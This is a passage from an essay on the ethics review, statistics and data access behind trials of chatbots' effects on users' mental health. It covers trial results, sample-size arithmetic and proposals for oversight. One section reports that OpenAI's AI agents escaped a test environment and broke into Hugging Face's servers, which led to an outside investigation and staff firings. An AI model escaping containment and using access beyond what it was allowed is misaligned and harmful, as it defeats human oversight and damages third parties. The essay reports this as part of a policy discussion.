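Investigators did scale down one trial in the United Kingdom, partly for ethical reasons. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, but the difference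 had disappeared by the follow-up.

The team limited the risk in three ways:

- It studied a single structured conversation in the general population, not the heavy use or use in a crisis that has caused the most concern. It attributes this choice partly to ethics and safety.
- It did not assign people to discuss more or less serious problems, which it said would be ethically very challenging.
- A second AI model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and any reply that it judged harmful was replaced. The team later estimated that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

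These limits were sensible, but they restrict what we can learn from the trial. It found no lasting harm from one conversation with a chatbot that had an extra safety filter, so it can't show what happens to someone who talks with an unfiltered chatbot for hours every night.

However, the case is poor evidence against university review, because the UK AI Security Institute led the trial, working with people from the company Limbic AI. The approval came from a research framework for the British civil service, not a university committee. The institute had also just helped run Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, which an Oxford ethics committee approved. That trial exposed people for longer, and to a behavior that the investigators suspected was harmful.

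University committees have allowed other risky trials as well. Stanford's committee approved the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and MIT's exempted the study in which Costello and colleagues let chatbots invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Review therefore doesn't block all such research, but these cases don't show how much it prevents, because studies that a committee stopped, or that a cautious investigator never proposed, don't get published.

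Ethics committees could help settle this by publishing how many investigators withdrew a study, shortened it or excluded a group of participants during review. They already have the original and final versions of each proposal. The counts would miss studies that nobody submitted, but they would be better evidence than the trials that went ahead.

There is also little sign so far that researchers are leaving universities because of ethics review. Some work both at a university and elsewhere, as Kirk did at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reviews its own trials, so researchers who move there still face review. Those who leave for a company may care more about pay, computing power or data than about avoiding review.

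### Why rare harms need so many people

The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle for universities, whatever their ethics committees decide. Suppose investigators want to know whether a new version of a chatbot makes suicidal planning more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This October 2025 estimate still seems to be the company's latest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than one billion. If the rate has not changed, about 1.5 million people show such signs each week.

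Now suppose the new version increases the rate by half, from 0.15% to 0.225%. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates:

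*n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00374 ÷ 0.00075² ≈ 52,000*

The trial would need about 104,000 people in total, roughly 50 times as many as Kirk and colleagues had in their four-week trial. Paying each person $100 for a month, as Fang and colleagues did, would alone cost more than $10 million. The same number of people is about one in 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly users.

The number depends heavily on the assumptions:

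| Rate with the current version | Rate with the new version | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.225% | 52,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.3% | 16,000 |
| 0.6% | 0.9% | 13,000 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |

The 0.6% row applies if the trial lasts four weeks and different people show signs of suicidal planning each week. But some people would probably show signs in more than one week, so the number needed would be between 13,000 and 52,000.

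OpenAI's measure is also imprecise. The company says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. If false positives are equally common in both arms, they make a real difference harder to detect, so the trial would need even more people. As with escalations, a chatbot that gets people to talk more about their feelings could look more dangerous than it is.

A university could afford the trial in the last row. If investigators recruited people so troubled that 10% would show signs of suicidal planning anyway, they would need fewer than 1,400 participants. But they would be giving a chatbot they suspected of encouraging suicide to the people most likely to kill themselves. An ethics committee should reject that trial, and I can't imagine one approving it.

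Universities therefore can't answer this question, because they can't afford the large trial with ordinary users and can't ethically run the one with high-risk participants. A company could run the large trial without exposing anyone to extra danger by comparing its current chatbot with a version it has good reason to think is safer.

### Who has the data

Even a university with enough money would usually need a company's help, and abolishing ethics review would not change that. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes how technology companies closely guard their data, test reports and access to their products. Governments and independent researchers therefore have to gather their own evidence, slowly and often indirectly.

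The shortage of evidence matters because lawmakers are already acting. Sixteen states passed laws on chatbots in the first seven months of 2026. JCOTS found little evidence that could establish which design features cause emotional harm in the population as a whole, which it attributes to the newness of the technology and the many factors involved. It still recommends legislation because it considers the observed risks serious enough to act on before the science is settled.

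Outside researchers can do more when companies cooperate. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how real people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. The two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that outside evaluators usually test.

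Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Because the research exposed no one to harm, it could not measure whether a chatbot made anyone's condition worse.

### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

A university can also run a trial with a company. The most developed example with a chatbot is Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, which had seven authors at MIT and four at OpenAI. The two institutions jointly obtained approval from WCG, the commercial board that later exempted the Sona trial.

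Participants downloaded the ordinary ChatGPT app and signed in with an account set up for the study. The team randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. It also assigned them to discuss whatever they liked, a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped technology). All nine resulting conditions required a daily conversation.

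Participants consented to having their conversations analyzed, and OpenAI removed personally identifiable information before sending the data to MIT. The team watched for extreme use, which did not occur, and gave people mental health resources on the consent form and after each survey.

People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The table compares the voice groups with the text group at the end, adjusted for time spent with the chatbot and for starting scores. A negative number means the voice group did better.

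| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences were very small, and the advantages disappeared among people who used the chatbot heavily. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

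Adjusting for how long people talked is a weakness, because the version they received influenced how long they chose to talk. People who talked for equally long on different versions may therefore be different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

Dropout is a larger concern. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study, compared with 89% in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The study excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so someone who stopped because the chatbot upset them would not appear in the results.

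The partnership gave MIT specially configured voices in a real product and more than 300,000 messages from it, which a university could hardly have obtained alone. In return, OpenAI helped to study its own product and handled the conversations first. The description of the methods does not include who would have made the final decision if MIT and OpenAI had disagreed about publishing something. OpenAI did put its name to unwelcome findings, such as the link between heavy use and loneliness, which is somewhat reassuring.

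### The precedent of Meta's election studies

The same worry about independence arose when Meta worked with outside academics to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. In one experiment, some consenting users saw posts in chronological order instead of their normal feeds for three months, which had no significant effect on political polarization. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's employees handled the raw data.

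Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous but did not consider the project a model for future partnerships. The academics had what he called "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and knew much more than they did about what was available to study.

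In 2024, another group of researchers reported that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. If so, people in the comparison group had a better feed than normal, and the experiment may have made the ordinary algorithm look less harmful than it was. A chatbot company could affect a trial in the same way, even unintentionally, by updating its model halfway through.

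An agreement between a university and a company could prevent some of these problems. It could guarantee the university's right to publish, require the company to record every change to the model, and let an independent statistician analyze the original data. A company might refuse such terms, but the university could treat a refusal as a sign that the research was less likely to be independent.

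### Can company researchers report what they find?

If companies run more of the research, the public will depend on the companies' employees being free to report bad news. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 has raised doubts about whether they are.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

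About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation." OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

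The three gave a different account. Korbak said communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he did it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR.

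Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The dispute concerned information about AI models and a security incident, not experiments on users, but it could affect such experiments whichever account is right. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak up. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may tell outside evaluators less to be safe.

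Company researchers sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI's employees did with MIT, but the public can't know how many other results went unpublished. A university may delay or refuse a trial, but it usually has less to lose commercially from the findings.

### What could be done about it

Faster, more specialized committees would help with the delays. Relias Media's article on social scientists includes a proposal that universities set up committees for individual academic units, whose members would better understand the units' methods. A committee that regularly reviewed chatbot trials would not have to work out each time what counts as a high dose of flattery or a reasonable escalation protocol. It could serve several universities, since few have enough of these trials to keep a committee busy. Its members might become too sympathetic to researchers in their own field, so it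 should also include clinicians and people who have been harmed by chatbots.

The Boston figures suggest that faster review alone would not change much, at least at universities whose committees are already fairly quick. A specialist committee would be more useful for making decisions consistent and for judging risky trials that a general committee might reject because they are unfamiliar.

Governments could also require outside review of risky company tests, as discussed in the previous section. Companies could use commercial review boards, as OpenAI did for its trial with MIT. But a company normally chooses and pays its board, so if one board refuses a test, the company may be able to find another that approves it. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the board or requiring companies to disclose earlier refusals. Outside review would reduce the difference in oversight and protect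 users, but it would not give universities more money, participants or data.

Shared monitoring boards would make trials safer at a lower cost. Instead of recruiting five experts for every trial, several universities and companies could use one standing board with its own statistician. Such a board might also notice harms that no single trial could detect. Suppose ten trials each give a similar chatbot to 1,000 people, and nobody has a psychiatric crisis. By the rule of three, each trial on its own can rule out only rates above about 0.3%:

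*one trial: 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%*

*ten trials together: 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%*

This works only if the trials define a crisis the same way and the chatbots are similar enough for the results to be combined, so the investigators would have to agree on definitions beforehand.

Giving researchers access to the results of company tests would probably do the most to fill the gap, because it addresses the problems of scale and data directly. JCOTS recommends that legislation require transparency from companies so that independent researchers can study the effects of chatbots. For a question like the one about suicidal planning, researchers would need the number of people in each arm, the number who showed signs of danger, and descriptions of the two versions and of how the company detected those signs. They could get this information without reading anyone's conversations.

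Companies worried about revealing their product plans could publish the results after a delay of, say, six months. If a test found serious danger, though, the company should send the results to a regulator immediately. The rule would also have to require companies to measure harm in their riskier tests. Otherwise, a company could comply by publishing only how often people came back to the chatbot.
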